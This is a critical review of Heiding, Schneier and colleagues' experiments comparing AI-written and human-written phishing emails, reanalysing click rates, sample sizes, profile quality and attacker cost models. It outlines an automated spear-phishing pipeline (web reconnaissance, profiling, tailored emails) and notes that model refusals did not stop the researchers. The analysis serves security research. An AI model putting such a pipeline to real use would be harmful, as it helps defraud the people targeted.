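# Heiding, Schneier and colleagues' studies of AI-written phishing compared with human experts

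## The 2023 study: GPT-4 against emails designed by hand

Phishing is online deception in which an attacker sends a message that looks legitimate, hoping that the recipient will click a link, give up information or pay. Most phishing sends the same text to many people, most of whom ignore it. Spear phishing tailors the message to a particular person or small group. According to Cedarbaum (2023), in *Can Better Training Reduce the Success Rate of Phishing Attacks?*, Google and the US cybersecurity agency CISA both attribute at least 90% of data breaches to phishing.

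Tailored phishing messages work better than generic ones, but they used to be expensive. Someone had to research the target, learn enough about their workplace and language to sound right, and write a message that couldn't be used on anyone else. In *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath (2024) say attackers had to choose between "cheap and ineffective or expensive and effective". Language models might remove that choice because they write fluent text at almost no cost.

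Fred Heiding, a security researcher at Harvard, ran two experiments to test how AI-written phishing emails compare with those by human experts. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Arun Vishwanath, a former professor of communication who now runs a research firm, worked on both, with a changing set of co-authors. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) reports the first experiment, which compared emails by OpenAI's GPT-4 with emails that people designed by hand. The final version appeared in *IEEE Access* in 2024 as *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models*. In the second experiment, in 2024, the researchers automated the whole process, including the research on each target.

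Both experiments measure success by click-through rate, the share of recipients who clicked the link in the email. The links in the 2023 emails led to a page explaining the study, so nobody could enter a password or lose money, and we don't know how many would have.

### The V-Triad

The emails designed by hand used the V-Triad, a three-part framework for what makes a deceptive message convincing. It comes from *The Weakest Link*, Vishwanath's 2022 book on phishing.

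Credibility concerns whether the message looks genuine to its reader. Compatibility concerns whether it makes sense for that person to receive it. Heiding and colleagues give the example of an email with a link to next semester's schedule, which can look perfectly official and still fail if the reader studies at a different university. Cedarbaum and Heiding and colleagues explain customizability slightly differently. Cedarbaum, in a review of Vishwanath's book, explains it as content in fields like the subject line that makes the email seem made for the recipient. Heiding and colleagues explain it as whether an email or website behaves the way the user expects, which they note applies more to websites than to emails.

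Companies test their staff by sending them fake phishing emails, but a low click rate may mean either that the staff are alert or that the email was unconvincing. Vishwanath also proposes using the V-Triad to grade how hard such a test was. Cedarbaum liked the idea but complained that the book rarely supports it with more than anecdotes. So the 2023 experiment also tests the V-Triad, and Vishwanath, who invented it, co-wrote the paper.

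In their paper on the second experiment, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) name the three elements of the V-Triad as visibility, vulnerability and volatility, and credit them to the same 2022 book by Vishwanath. This looks like a mistake. Cedarbaum's review of the book lists credibility, compatibility and customizability, as does the 2023 paper, which Vishwanath co-wrote and which reproduces the book's diagram of them. A page after the odd list, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues also describe improving their emails' credibility and relevance in line with the V-Triad, which only makes sense with the original three elements.

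### One gift-card email per group

The researchers recruited volunteers with flyers and mailing lists at a university, which they identify as Harvard in the version they wrote for the Black Hat security conference. They promised each volunteer a $5 Amazon gift card. Volunteers first answered a few questions about their hobbies, the brands they had bought from lately, the newsletters they read, and which emails they liked or disliked getting.

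The researchers told participants to expect targeted marketing emails, but did not mention phishing or that they would track who clicked. They considered this deception necessary because people who know they are in a phishing test become suspicious. The university's ethics board reviewed the plan beforehand. Bots had also found the sign-up survey, so the researchers excluded anyone who finished it in under 30 seconds (real people took four or five minutes). They then randomly assigned the remaining 112 participants to four groups of about 28.

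Every group's email offered a Starbucks gift card. The control group received an ordinary phishing email aimed at Starbucks customers, which the researchers had found online. Another group received an email that GPT-4 wrote from a one-sentence request. The researchers designed the V-Triad group's email by hand. The last group received what the researchers call a combined email. GPT-4 wrote the text, but the researchers used the V-Triad to shape the request, kept trying until they were satisfied with the result, and improved the layout. Anyone who did not click got the same email again a few days later.

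The researchers did not tailor the emails to each volunteer's sign-up answers. The answers varied too widely, and the researchers wanted everyone in a group to read the same text, so they used one brand, Starbucks, for all 112 volunteers. More than 60% of volunteers had named Amazon, while the researchers report only "more than 5%" for Starbucks. The hand-designed email therefore suited a student body rather than an individual, and in the 2026 paper the authors class their earlier study as "semi-personalized".

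### What the ranges mean

The authors give two click-through rates for each group because they counted the same people in two ways. The difference between the two rates is therefore not a margin of error.

| Group | Counting everyone | Without silent non-clickers | Share of the group removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 19% | 28% | about 32% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% | about 32% |
| V-Triad | 69% | 79% | about 13% |
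| Combined | 43% | 81% | about 47% |

The lower rate is clicks divided by everyone in the group. The higher rate leaves out people who neither clicked nor answered the follow-up survey. Only 77 of the 112 participants answered the survey and collected their gift card. All 112 had said at the start that they wanted it, so Heiding and colleagues reason that those who didn't respond probably don't check their email much, and someone who never saw the phishing email can't be said to have resisted it. Because the exclusion removes only non-clickers, it can only raise the rate.

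The last column follows from the other two and is not in the paper. If c people out of n clicked, and the researchers removed d silent ones, then the lower rate is c/n and the higher rate is c/(n − d). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 1 − d/n, where d/n is the share removed. For the GPT-4 group that is 30/44, or 0.68, so the researchers removed about 32% of the group. With 28 people in each group, the four shares add up to about 35 people, which matches 112 − 77.

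Both rates are flawed. Counting everyone treats an unread email as a failed deception. But leaving out the 35 people who didn't respond may exclude some of the most alert people in the study, because someone who has just seen through a fake gift-card offer has good reason to ignore the next email about a gift card, even a real one.

This matters most for the combined email. By the same arithmetic, about 82% of non-clickers in the combined group stayed silent, compared with between 40% and 45% in each of the other three groups. Perhaps that was chance, but it means the 81% click rate leaves out almost half the group. Heiding and colleagues conclude that the combined approach did "almost as well or better" than the V-Triad alone. That holds for the higher rates, 81% against 79%. When everyone is counted, the combined email did a good deal worse, at 43% against 69%.

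The paper also gives two different success rates for the V-Triad. The authors report 69–79%, but when they estimate costs later in the paper, they put the rate at "up to 66%".

### Did human design beat GPT-4?

For these two emails and these volunteers, the V-Triad did better than GPT-4. This holds under either counting method, since the V-Triad's lower rate, 69%, is well above GPT-4's higher one, 44%. Chance differences in the random assignment are unlikely to explain the result. With 28 people per group and everyone counted, the gap is 39 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 15 to 63 (a rough calculation from the published rates, not a figure from the paper).

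The experiment is much worse at detecting smaller differences, because the authors chose their sample size on the assumption that the effects would be large. GPT-4's email beat the control email by 11 points when all participants are counted, but the same rough calculation gives an interval from 11 points worse to 33 points better. GPT-4's email probably did better than an ordinary scam email from the internet, but the study can't establish that.

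A bigger problem is that the researchers tested only one email per method. Adding participants would give a more precise estimate of how well that email did, but would not show how well another email made by the same method would do, and emails vary widely. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organization over eight months. HR Dive reported that 1.8% of employees clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. That is a seventeenfold difference, whereas the V-Triad email beat GPT-4's by a factor of about two.

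All four emails in the 2023 study made the same offer in the name of the same brand, so the subject can't explain the gap, but other differences can. The researchers added a logo to the hand-designed email and trimmed the text. They also list the recipient's name and a button among the features they included to satisfy the V-Triad. But the sample emails in the 2023 preprint by Heiding and colleagues show that GPT-4's email also greeted the reader by first name and referred to a button, so those two features can't account for much of the gap. The logo might, but it is part of the layout and doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the words.

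The hand-designed email also named the university, while GPT-4's did not, even though the researchers had asked for an email to that university's students. They note that a minor correction to the request fixed this, and the combined email did name the university. The comparison used GPT-4's uncorrected draft, so part of what the study measures as human skill may be the difference between a first draft and a checked one.

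The university's name may have mattered for another reason, which the authors do not discuss. The volunteers had signed up for a university study that promised them a gift card, so they could easily have mistaken an email offering a gift card to that university's students for their reward. If so, this would have helped the V-Triad email and the combined email, but not GPT-4's.

Heiding and colleagues do discuss two other features of the emails. All of them came from a personal address instead of a company one, and eight participants (7%) said afterwards that this was strange. The emails also had a footer explaining that they belonged to a research study and did not come from Starbucks, and one participant mentioned the footer. Heiding and colleagues answer that the address and footer were identical in every group, so they should not affect the differences between groups. This answer is reasonable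 but incomplete, because an identical footer cancels out only if it affects readers of every email equally. A footer about a university study may well have reassured people more when the text above it named the university.

The answer also doesn't make the absolute percentages realistic. People who have volunteered for a study and are expecting marketing emails are easy to phish, and Heiding and colleagues expect generic phishing to do worse in real life than the 19% they measured. The V-Triad's 69–79% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often students, let alone employees, fall for a good phishing email.

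Other comparisons of people and models give mixed support. Heiding and colleagues cite one by IBM's X-Force security team, in which human experts did slightly better. In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), participants ranked text messages and marked the ones they would have clicked, which included 28.0% of GPT-4's messages and 21.3% of the human ones. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the study measured intentions instead of clicks.

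The largest test is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, a 2026 field experiment by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues with about 7,700 participants. According to a summary by the security company Phishing Tackle, generic emails had similar click rates whether a person (4.1%) or a model (3.7%) wrote them. Tailored emails from an automated system reached 10.0%, and tailored emails written by people reached 24.2%, though only 100 recipients got those. The direction matches the 2023 result. The click rates also suggest that the human advantage lies in tailoring, since people had almost no advantage with generic emails.

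### The same offer, trusted and distrusted

The researchers also asked participants to explain in their own words why they had clicked or not. They sorted the answers into six topics, including the email's look, language, offer and sender, and divided each topic into reasons for trust and reasons for suspicion. The answers often contradicted each other. Some people clicked because they wanted the free gift card, while others stayed away because, as one put it, "The company would never give away things for free". Heiding and colleagues conclude that what makes one person fall for a phishing email makes another avoid it, so both phishing and the training against it have to be tailored to the individual.

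The contradiction is believable, and it is a problem for any training that teaches everyone the same warning signs. But participants gave these reasons afterward, once the researchers had prompted them to look for something suspicious. The researchers suspect that this prompting led some participants to notice the sender's address. Everyone in a group also got essentially the same email, so the experiment never tested the personalized approach that the researchers recommend based on its results.

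### The 60% figure

In May 2024 Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath wrote up the results for the *Harvard Business Review*. They reported that 60% of participants "fell victim to artificial intelligence (AI)-automated phishing", which they called comparable to the success rate of messages written by human experts. They attributed the figure to research they had published earlier that year, a description that fits the *IEEE Access* paper, and described their work on full automation separately as new research.

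The range for GPT-4's own emails was 30–44%, well below 60%. Further down, the article gives one rate per group: 37% for GPT-4 alone, twice that (74%) for the emails designed by hand with the V-Triad, and 62% for the combined emails. Each rate is the exact midpoint of the range in the paper, which is strange to report because it averages two ways of counting the same people. Only the combined group's rate is near 60%, and the article labels that group "semi-automated" because human experts had checked the emails against the V-Triad.

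## The 2024 study: research, writing and sending by AI

In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 only wrote the text of an offer that the researchers had already chosen. For the second experiment, Heiding and colleagues built a tool that looked each person up online, chose what to offer them, and wrote the text.

The tool first gathered public information about each volunteer, a step called reconnaissance. OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web and usually stopped after two to five sources, such as a personal website or a page on their workplace's website. The tool compiled the findings into a profile of the person's interests, work and colleagues, which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to write them an email. The tool then sent the email and recorded whether the recipient clicked the link, which led to a survey about the study. Most models refused direct requests for phishing emails, but the refusals did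 not stop the researchers.

The researchers call this process "fully automated", and nobody touched the individual emails in that group. But they did a good deal of work beforehand, comparing emails from several models before choosing Claude, then writing and testing the long instructions it followed. Those instructions drew on the V-Triad, the framework they also used to write emails by hand. So the AI emails also relied on human expertise, which the researchers supplied once and reused for every recipient.

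### Four groups and 44 clicks

The researchers recruited volunteers around universities much as they had in 2023. They used the same cover story about targeted marketing emails and offered a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. This time volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work when they signed up. The researchers randomly divided the 101 participants into four groups.

The control group received a reworked ordinary spam email about an academic workshop. The expert group received an email that the authors wrote themselves, inviting students of any subject to apply for research positions. The tool wrote and sent the third group's emails without human review. For the fourth group, two of the authors checked each profile and email and could correct either before the tool sent the message.

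| Emails | Clicked | Click-through rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human expert | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Fully automated | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| Human-checked | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

Most of the counts are worked out from the published percentages, and the intervals follow from the counts. (At one point the authors give the two AI groups as 25 automated and 26 human-checked, but the 53.8% they report for the automated emails is not a possible share of 25 people.)

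The automated emails clearly did better than the control, by 42 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of about 20 to 65. The ratio between the two click rates is much less certain. In the study's preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) described the automated emails as 350% better than the control, or four and a half times as successful. But the control group had only three clicks, and one more or one fewer would have changed that ratio to 3.5 or 7.

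The preprint also reports that only 60 of the 101 volunteers were active after signing up, meaning that they clicked or claimed their reward within a week. The authors left this figure out of the results in the journal version. As in 2023, they suggest that inactive volunteers may rarely check their email, which could apply to 41 of the 57 people who didn't click.

The sign-up briefing may also have helped the tailored emails. The researchers had told volunteers to expect messages based on the background they had given, so an email that mentioned someone's field matched what that person had agreed to receive. The control email mentioned an academic event but nothing about the reader.

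### "On par with human experts"

Heiding and colleagues conclude that the automated emails performed "on par" with those by human experts. The two rates are almost identical, at 53.8% and 54.2%. But the groups were too small to rule out a large difference in either direction. The 95% interval runs from about 27 points in the AI's favor to 28 points in the experts' favor (again a rough calculation from the counts).

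The researchers had planned for 100 to 125 participants because they assumed the effects would be large. That is enough people to distinguish effective phishing from ineffective phishing, but not to rank two effective kinds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap between the experts and the AI, they would have needed nearly 400 people in each group.

The two kinds of email also differed in more than who wrote them, a problem that more participants would not have fixed. The AI wrote a separate email for each recipient, while the experts sent one message to their whole group. The authors acknowledge this difference, calling the AI's emails "hyper-personalized" and their own "semi-personalized". They say their message worked because everyone in the sample was a student or researcher, and they would expect it to do worse with a more mixed audience.

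The experiment compares emails that AI tailored to each target with a shared message written by human experts. We don't know how the experts would have done if they had tailored each email too. The researchers looked up four targets by hand and wrote to each individually to time themselves, but they report no click rate for those emails.

The human experts had also built the AI tool. Nothing suggests that they held back, but a comparison with outside professional phishing testers would have been more convincing.

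A formatting mistake makes the experts' 54% even harder to interpret. In 11 of their 24 emails, a link that should have covered a few words ran to the end of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked (73%), compared with 5 of the 13 who got the email as intended (38%). Heiding and colleagues instead compare the 11 with the whole expert group, which understates the gap because that group includes the 11.

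With so few people, even the larger gap could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, which is not in the paper, gives p ≈ 0.12. The authors suggest, among other things, that the long link may have drawn more attention. It would also have been easier to press by accident. If the mistake did raise the number of clicks, the experts' email would normally have done worse than 54%, and "on par" understates the AI's relative performance.

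The participants' comments suggest that they noticed the tailoring. In both AI groups, about 40% of survey responses mentioned personalization as a reason to trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group. The researchers sorted these comments by discussing them, and acknowledge that independent readers might have sorted them differently. Despite the extra trust, the AI emails did not get more clicks than the shared message.

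### How good the profiles were

The authors graded the tool's research themselves and judged 88% of the profiles accurate and sufficient. Another 8% described the right person but contained too little correct information, and 4% were about somebody else.

These targets were easier to find than most. Volunteers had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, which the researchers say made it easy to identify even people with common names. In a field experiment at a German university, Czybik and colleagues searched the web using only staff email addresses and found public information linked to 4,010 of 7,741 employees, or 52%. Their search was simpler than the 2024 tool's, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the 88% clearly doesn't mean that AI can profile 88% of any organization's members.

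In the human-checked group, Heiding and colleagues corrected the research for 8% of the emails and the text of 48%. Three quarters of the text edits changed only one or a few words, and they doubt that these were necessary. They conclude that human checking is already becoming redundant. The click rate was only two percentage points higher with checking, which fits that view, but the groups are again too small to rule out a real benefit.

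The 48% is hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding that 71% of the AI emails needed no changes. That figure comes from a table that counts an email as needing changes if they edited it before sending or would have liked to edit it afterward. If the table covers all 51 AI emails, about 15 needed changes. Twelve of these were in the human-checked group, which leaves only about 3 of the 26 automated emails. Since the same tool wrote both sets, the researchers probably applied a stricter standard when they could still edit the email. The quality scores are therefore a rough guide at best.

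### Progress since 2023

In their discussion, the authors compare the 88% for accurate profiles with "only 25% achieving the highest quality rating in 2023". This comparison is a mistake, because the 25% is the share of 2023 emails whose text needed no changes, and their table lists the 2023 profile scores as not available.

The comparable figure for 2024 is 71%, the share of emails whose text needed no changes. A rise from 25% to 71% would still be large, but the 2023 scores are all multiples of 25%, so they could come from as few as four emails. The authors also project a linear trend to 2025 from these two years alone.

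In the preprint, Heiding and colleagues call their results a "significant improvement" on the previous year, when AI models still needed human help to match experts. Counting all participants, the click rate rose from 30% for GPT-4's email in 2023 to 54% for the automated emails in 2024. With groups of 28 and 26 people, a rough 95% interval for that change runs from a 2-point drop to a 49-point rise.

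The gap between people and AI closed because the AI's rate rose and the rate for emails designed by hand fell from 69% to 54%. The volunteers and the offers were different, which is a more plausible explanation for the fall than human experts getting worse at phishing in a year. Those differences could have affected the AI's rate just as much.

Even if the improvement is real, better models don't account for all of it. In 2023 GPT-4 was given a one-sentence request, while in 2024 Claude was given a researched profile of each recipient and instructions that people had refined through testing. To isolate the effect of a better model, the researchers would have had to run GPT-4 in the new tool or give Claude the old one-sentence request.

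### A field test on a whole university

The 2024 study included no emails that a person had tailored to each recipient. Czybik and colleagues tested such emails in a field experiment, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. The human-tailored emails did far better than the AI's (24.2% against 10.0%).

The person, a senior researcher with phishing experience, had the same information as the AI and spent seven minutes on each of 100 recipients. Only 24 people clicked on these emails, but the whole 95% interval, about 17% to 34%, is well above the AI's rate.

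This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because Czybik and colleagues used much weaker models. They wanted to imitate an attacker who avoids commercial AI services, so they chose small open models that run on a single graphics processor. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles. They therefore regard their 10.0% as a lower bound on what AI can do.

Neither experiment compared a leading model with a person who tailored each email. Heiding and colleagues tested a leading model against experts who didn't tailor their emails individually, while Czybik and colleagues tested small models against an expert who did.

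The way Czybik and colleagues formed their groups also affects how much personalization seems to help. The 3,731 employees without public information could only receive generic emails. From the 4,010 with public information, the researchers randomly picked 100 for human-tailored emails and 600 for generic ones, and assigned the remaining 3,310 to AI-tailored emails.

The researchers had therefore found nothing about most of the people who received a generic email, and these people clicked less. Among employees with public information, 32 of the 600 who received a generic email clicked, or 5.3%. Compared with that rate, AI personalization nearly doubled clicks, whereas Czybik and colleagues say it almost tripled them. The smaller effect is the fairer estimate, and it is still far too large to be due to chance.

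More information about a person did not make the AI's emails work better. Czybik and colleagues divided the employees with public information into three groups by the length of their profiles. The AI's emails had click rates of 12.7% and 12.1% in the groups with short and medium profiles, but only 6.3% in the group with long ones. Comparing the emails with the profiles, the researchers found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles and drift from the specifics. People with a large public presence may also be warier. They clicked slightly less on generic emails too, but that difference could be due to chance.

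These rates are far below the 54% in the 2024 study, probably in large part because the audiences differed. The university trains its staff regularly. A week before the first phishing emails, every participant received a message announcing the exercise, with training material and instructions to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked more when nobody had warned them. The 2024 volunteers had signed up to receive emails and were waiting for a reward.

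The generic emails support this explanation, since volunteers clicked on the 2024 control email about three times as often as the university's staff clicked on generic phishing (3.9%). Even the human-tailored emails in the field experiment had less than half the click rate of the experts' shared message among volunteers. The 54% click rate is useful for comparing groups within the 2024 study, but it is a poor estimate of how often people in a trained workplace would click.

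Heiding and Lermen later sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California, some of whom clicked (*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, 2025). They did not compare these emails with human-written ones, so the test doesn't show which work better.

### How the figures spread

News coverage has overstated the evidence that AI outperforms people. In September 2026 the Utah news site KSL published *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*, which reported that AI messages fooled people about 28% of the time and human ones 21% in research from Brigham Young University (BYU).

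These figures match the results of a text-message study that Francia, Taylor and colleagues (2024) carried out at the university, *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, and don't come from a new experiment. That study had just 25 participants, who marked the messages they would have clicked, so the figures are not click rates. The human-written messages came from students, who had 15 minutes to write up to four.

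KSL also reported that AI matched or outperformed people "in 80% of cases". This looks like a misreading of an estimate by Francia and colleagues, who found an 80.3% probability that AI messages are more effective than human ones, by however small a margin. That figure describes their confidence that AI has an advantage, not the share of cases in which AI did better.

The university's researchers did run a new study in 2026, but it had no human-written messages. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) told 180 working adults in the US that they would see simulated phishing emails, then asked them to rate emails written by GPT-4o. The emails used four levels of detail about the participant's job. With each added level, the odds that someone said they would click rose by 28%, a figure unrelated to the 28% in the news. Participants also said that wrong or vague details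 made them suspicious, so a profile of the wrong person could be worse for an attacker than having none.

The 54% click rate from the 2024 study has also been presented misleadingly. The news article *AI phishing scams are now more effective than manmade ones* compares the 54% for AI emails with 12% for "generic, manmade" ones. The 12% is the click rate for the control group, which received reworked spam. The emails that human experts wrote for the same experiment also had a click rate of 54%.

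## What an attack costs and whether it pays

In the 2024 study, the AI emails and the experts' email had almost the same click rate, so any advantage AI has over a skilled human must come from its cost. Heiding and colleagues estimated that cost in both studies, using a different model each time.

### The 2023 estimate

Heiding and colleagues added a cost model to the journal version of their first study. They calculated how much money each successful attack would have to bring in to pay for the attacker's time. They counted every click as a success and valued time at $34.55 an hour, the average US wage in January 2024.

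Break-even revenue per click = (hourly wage × hours) ÷ (click rate × number of targets)

Heiding, Schneier and colleagues estimated that designing emails by hand with the V-Triad for 112 targets takes 590 minutes of work, which costs $339.74. At a click rate of 66%, the emails produce about 74 clicks, so each click has to bring in $4.60 to cover the cost.

| Method | Minutes for 112 targets | Assumed click rate | Break-even revenue per click | Cost per target |
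|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by hand | 590 | 66% | $4.60 | $3.03 |
| Combined | 127 | 43% | $1.52 | $0.65 |
| Ordinary phishing | 15 | 19% | $0.41 | $0.08 |
| Fully automated spear phishing | 15 | 66% | $0.12 | $0.08 |
| GPT-4 alone | 5 | 30% | $0.09 | $0.03 |

The last column is not in the paper. The paper calls its break-even figures the cost per attack attempt and defines an attempt as one email. This label is wrong, because an email designed by hand costs $3.03 in the paper's model, and $4.60 is the cost per click.

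The $0.12 for full automation was a projection, because the researchers had not yet built their tool. They assumed it would take 15 minutes to run, like an ordinary phishing campaign, and would get as many clicks as the emails designed by hand.

The 590 minutes are also a rough guess. The researchers estimated how long an attacker would take to research the targets from the time volunteers spent on the sign-up survey. At four or five minutes each, that comes to between 450 and 560 minutes, but an email shared by a whole group needed very little of this research.

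Heiding and colleagues say that the 127 minutes for the combined emails also come from the survey times, but that is hard to understand because it is barely one minute per volunteer. If the combined emails had needed the same research and no writing time, the formula would give a break-even of about $5.40 to $6.70 per click. That is higher than for the hand-designed emails, because the combined email had a lower click rate. The threefold saving in the table therefore depends on a number that they don't explain.

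### Measured times and fees

In the second study, Heiding and colleagues did the tool's work by hand for four targets. They spent an average of 23 minutes and 27 seconds on research and 10 minutes and 10 seconds on writing the email, or about 34 minutes per target. When the tool did the work and a person checked it, the person spent 2 minutes and 41 seconds per email. Full automation required no human work on individual emails, and each email cost about four cents in fees to OpenAI and Anthropic.

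The human-checked method therefore took 92% less time than working by hand. The conclusion of the 2026 paper mistakenly reports this as a 92% reduction in cost for AI systems in general. The online summary, *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*, correctly describes it as a saving in time for the human-checked method. The mistake understates how much full automation would reduce costs. At the US wage, 34 minutes of work costs about $19, so replacing it with four cents in fees would cut the cost by more than 99%.

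Other estimates of the fees are similar. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) put the cost of generating 1,000 tailored emails with Claude at $10, or one cent each. Czybik and colleagues spent about 3 cents per email in their field experiment. They also say that a budget of $150 was enough for 3,310 people, or about 4.5 cents each.

In their 2023 model, the authors assumed that additional automated emails would cost nothing, so a campaign against a million people cost the same $8.64 as one against 112. At four cents per email, the fees alone for a million emails would be $40,000.

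### Profit per hour

The second cost model estimates what an attacker would earn, and includes the fact that most clicks bring in no money.

Profit per hour = (payoff × click rate × conversion rate − fixed cost) ÷ hours per email − hourly wage

The conversion rate is the share of clicks that bring the attacker money. Because the formula subtracts a wage, a positive result means that phishing pays better than an ordinary job. (The cost formula printed in the paper has the wrong sign in front of the fixed cost, but the published results follow the correct version.)

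Heiding and colleagues assume each successful fraud brings in $136. They allow one minute of human time for an automated email, 4 minutes and 24 seconds for a human-checked one, 30 minutes for one written by an expert and 15 minutes for a control email. They don't explain why human checking takes longer here than the 2 minutes and 41 seconds they report elsewhere. The fixed cost is five cents for AI emails and one cent for the others.

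At the middle conversion rate, 2.35%, an automated email brings in $136 × 53.8% × 2.35%, or about $1.72, which leaves $1.67 after the fixed cost. An attacker who sends 60 an hour makes about $100, $65.7 more than the US wage. An expert's email also earns about $1.72 after costs, but at two emails an hour the expert makes $3.44, $31.1 less than the wage.

| Conversion rate and wage | Control | Human expert | Fully automated | Human-checked |
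|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6%, US | −$34.2 | −$33.7 | −$11.2 | −$24.6 |
| 2.35%, US | −$33.1 | −$31.1 | $65.7 | $7.4 |
| 7.9%, US | −$29.6 | −$22.9 | $309.6 | $108.8 |
| 0.6%, global | −$1.9 | −$1.4 | $21.1 | $7.7 |
| 2.35%, global | −$0.8 | $1.2 | $98.0 | $39.7 |
| 7.9%, global | $2.7 | $9.4 | $341.9 | $141.1 |

The global wage of $2.25 an hour is the authors' estimate of the world average. Full automation has the highest profit in every row, but it loses money at the US wage if the conversion rate is low.

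An automated email and an expert's email earn nearly the same amount, so the difference in hourly profit comes almost entirely from time. It therefore depends heavily on the figure of one minute per automated email, which the researchers did not measure. They say elsewhere that full automation removes all manual time, but the formula would divide by zero if the time were zero. At two minutes, the $65.7 would shrink to about $16. Automation would still do much better than an expert who needs half an hour per email.

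### How many targets an attacker needs

The hourly profits leave out the cost of building the tool. The researchers estimate that development took 260 hours, which at $62 an hour for a machine learning engineer comes to $16,120. At the global wage, an attacker would have to target 2,832 people to recover that cost at the high conversion rate, 9,878 at the middle one and 45,860 at the low one.

These break-even numbers are the development cost divided by the profit per target. At the middle conversion rate, for example, each target yields about $1.63 after fees and wages, so the attacker breaks even at roughly 9,900 targets ($16,120 ÷ $1.63). The calculation uses a US engineer's wage for the developer but $2.25 an hour for the person running the tool. An attacker who could hire a cheaper developer would break even with fewer targets.

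Heiding and colleagues also say that AI is more profitable than human experts for groups of around 5,000 people, whatever the conversion rate. This doesn't follow from the inputs in the 2026 paper. At $2.25 an hour, half an hour of expert work costs $1.13, so automation saves just over $1 per target. That saving would cover the cost of the tool only after about 15,400 to 16,000 targets.

The sentence about 5,000 people comes from the preprint, in which Heiding and colleagues used an average Russian wage of $5.47. With that wage, the same calculation gives about 6,200 targets, which is fairly close. They later lowered the wage but did not change the sentence. Even 5,000 emails would take an expert 2,500 hours at half an hour each, so few attackers would face this choice.

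### "Up to 50 times" more profitable

The best-known claim from the economic analysis is that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large. The claim appears in the preprint, the 2026 paper and Heiding and colleagues' 2025 conference abstract, but none of them includes the calculation.

The closest match to the figure of 50 is in the preprint's table of hourly profits. At the Russian wage and the high conversion rate, automated phishing made $338.6 an hour and expert phishing $6.1, a ratio of about 55. The experts made a profit only in this case, so no other case in the table gives a meaningful ratio. With the lower wage in the 2026 paper, the ratio is about 36 at the high conversion rate and 82 at the middle one. The 2026 paper still gives the figure as 50.

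If this is where the claim comes from, it doesn't depend on a large audience, because the hourly profits are the same for any number of targets. For the same large audience, the total profit from automation would be about 2.7 times the experts' at the middle conversion rate and 1.2 times at the high one, using the 2026 inputs and ignoring the cost of the tool. The hourly ratio still matters to an attacker who is short of time, because automation lets one person reach far more people in an hour. But it is very sensitive to the wage, since the experts' profit, the ratio's denominator, is close to zero.

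### One message, many recipients

A more basic problem with the human expert row is that it combines the click rate of a cheap method with the cost of an expensive one. The click rate comes from the experts' shared message, but the authors count 30 minutes of work for each recipient, roughly the time it took to research and write to one person.

If the experts had taken 30 minutes to write the shared message, that would be 75 seconds for each of its 24 recipients. At the US wage and the middle conversion rate, the loss of $31 an hour would become a profit of about $48 an hour. With 30 recipients, the profit would be about $69 an hour, slightly more than for the automated emails. Heiding and colleagues don't report how long the message took to write, but by the same calculation the attack would have paid better than an average US job if the writing took less than about 70 minutes.

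A shared message would probably not keep a 54% click rate in a larger campaign with more varied recipients. Heiding and colleagues point out that writing a new message for each kind of recipient takes considerable effort. That is still much less work than writing one for each person.

Heiding and colleagues treat ordinary phishing even less favorably. In their 2023 model, they counted 15 minutes of work for the whole batch, but in the later model they counted 15 minutes for every control email, although everyone in the control group received the same text. Counting the 15 minutes once for all 26 recipients turns the loss of $33 an hour into a profit of about $3. With 70 recipients, the hourly profit would match that of the automated emails, and mass phishing campaigns are usually much larger. If ordinary phishing usually lost money, as they found, it would be hard to explain why there is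 so much of it.

Profit per target is a better way to compare automation with mass phishing, because neither needs much human time per email. At the middle conversion rate and the study's click rates, an automated email earns about $1.67 and a control email about $0.36. But an attacker would need about 12,300 targets before the extra $1.31 per target covered the cost of the tool.

### From a click to a loss

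Neither experiment measured how many clicks would lead to a loss, so the researchers used conversion rates from legitimate marketing, which range from 0.6% for real estate to 7.9% for food and drink, with a median of 2.35%. They acknowledge that the rate for phishing could be higher, because people who fall for the email may be easier to deceive again, or lower, because they may realize their mistake before entering a password.

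Heiding and colleagues say that the research literature has no credible estimates of this rate. But *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which had co-authors at PayPal and Google, had followed large phishing attacks from beginning to end. According to the security company PhishingBox, the study found that 7.42% of known visitors to the phishing sites suffered a fraudulent transaction. All of those sites imitated a single organization, so the rate may not apply to other kinds of phishing. It is still more relevant than the rate for real estate advertising, and it is close to Heiding and colleagues' high estimate. At 7.42%, automated phishing would make about $290 an hour at the US wage instead of $65.7.

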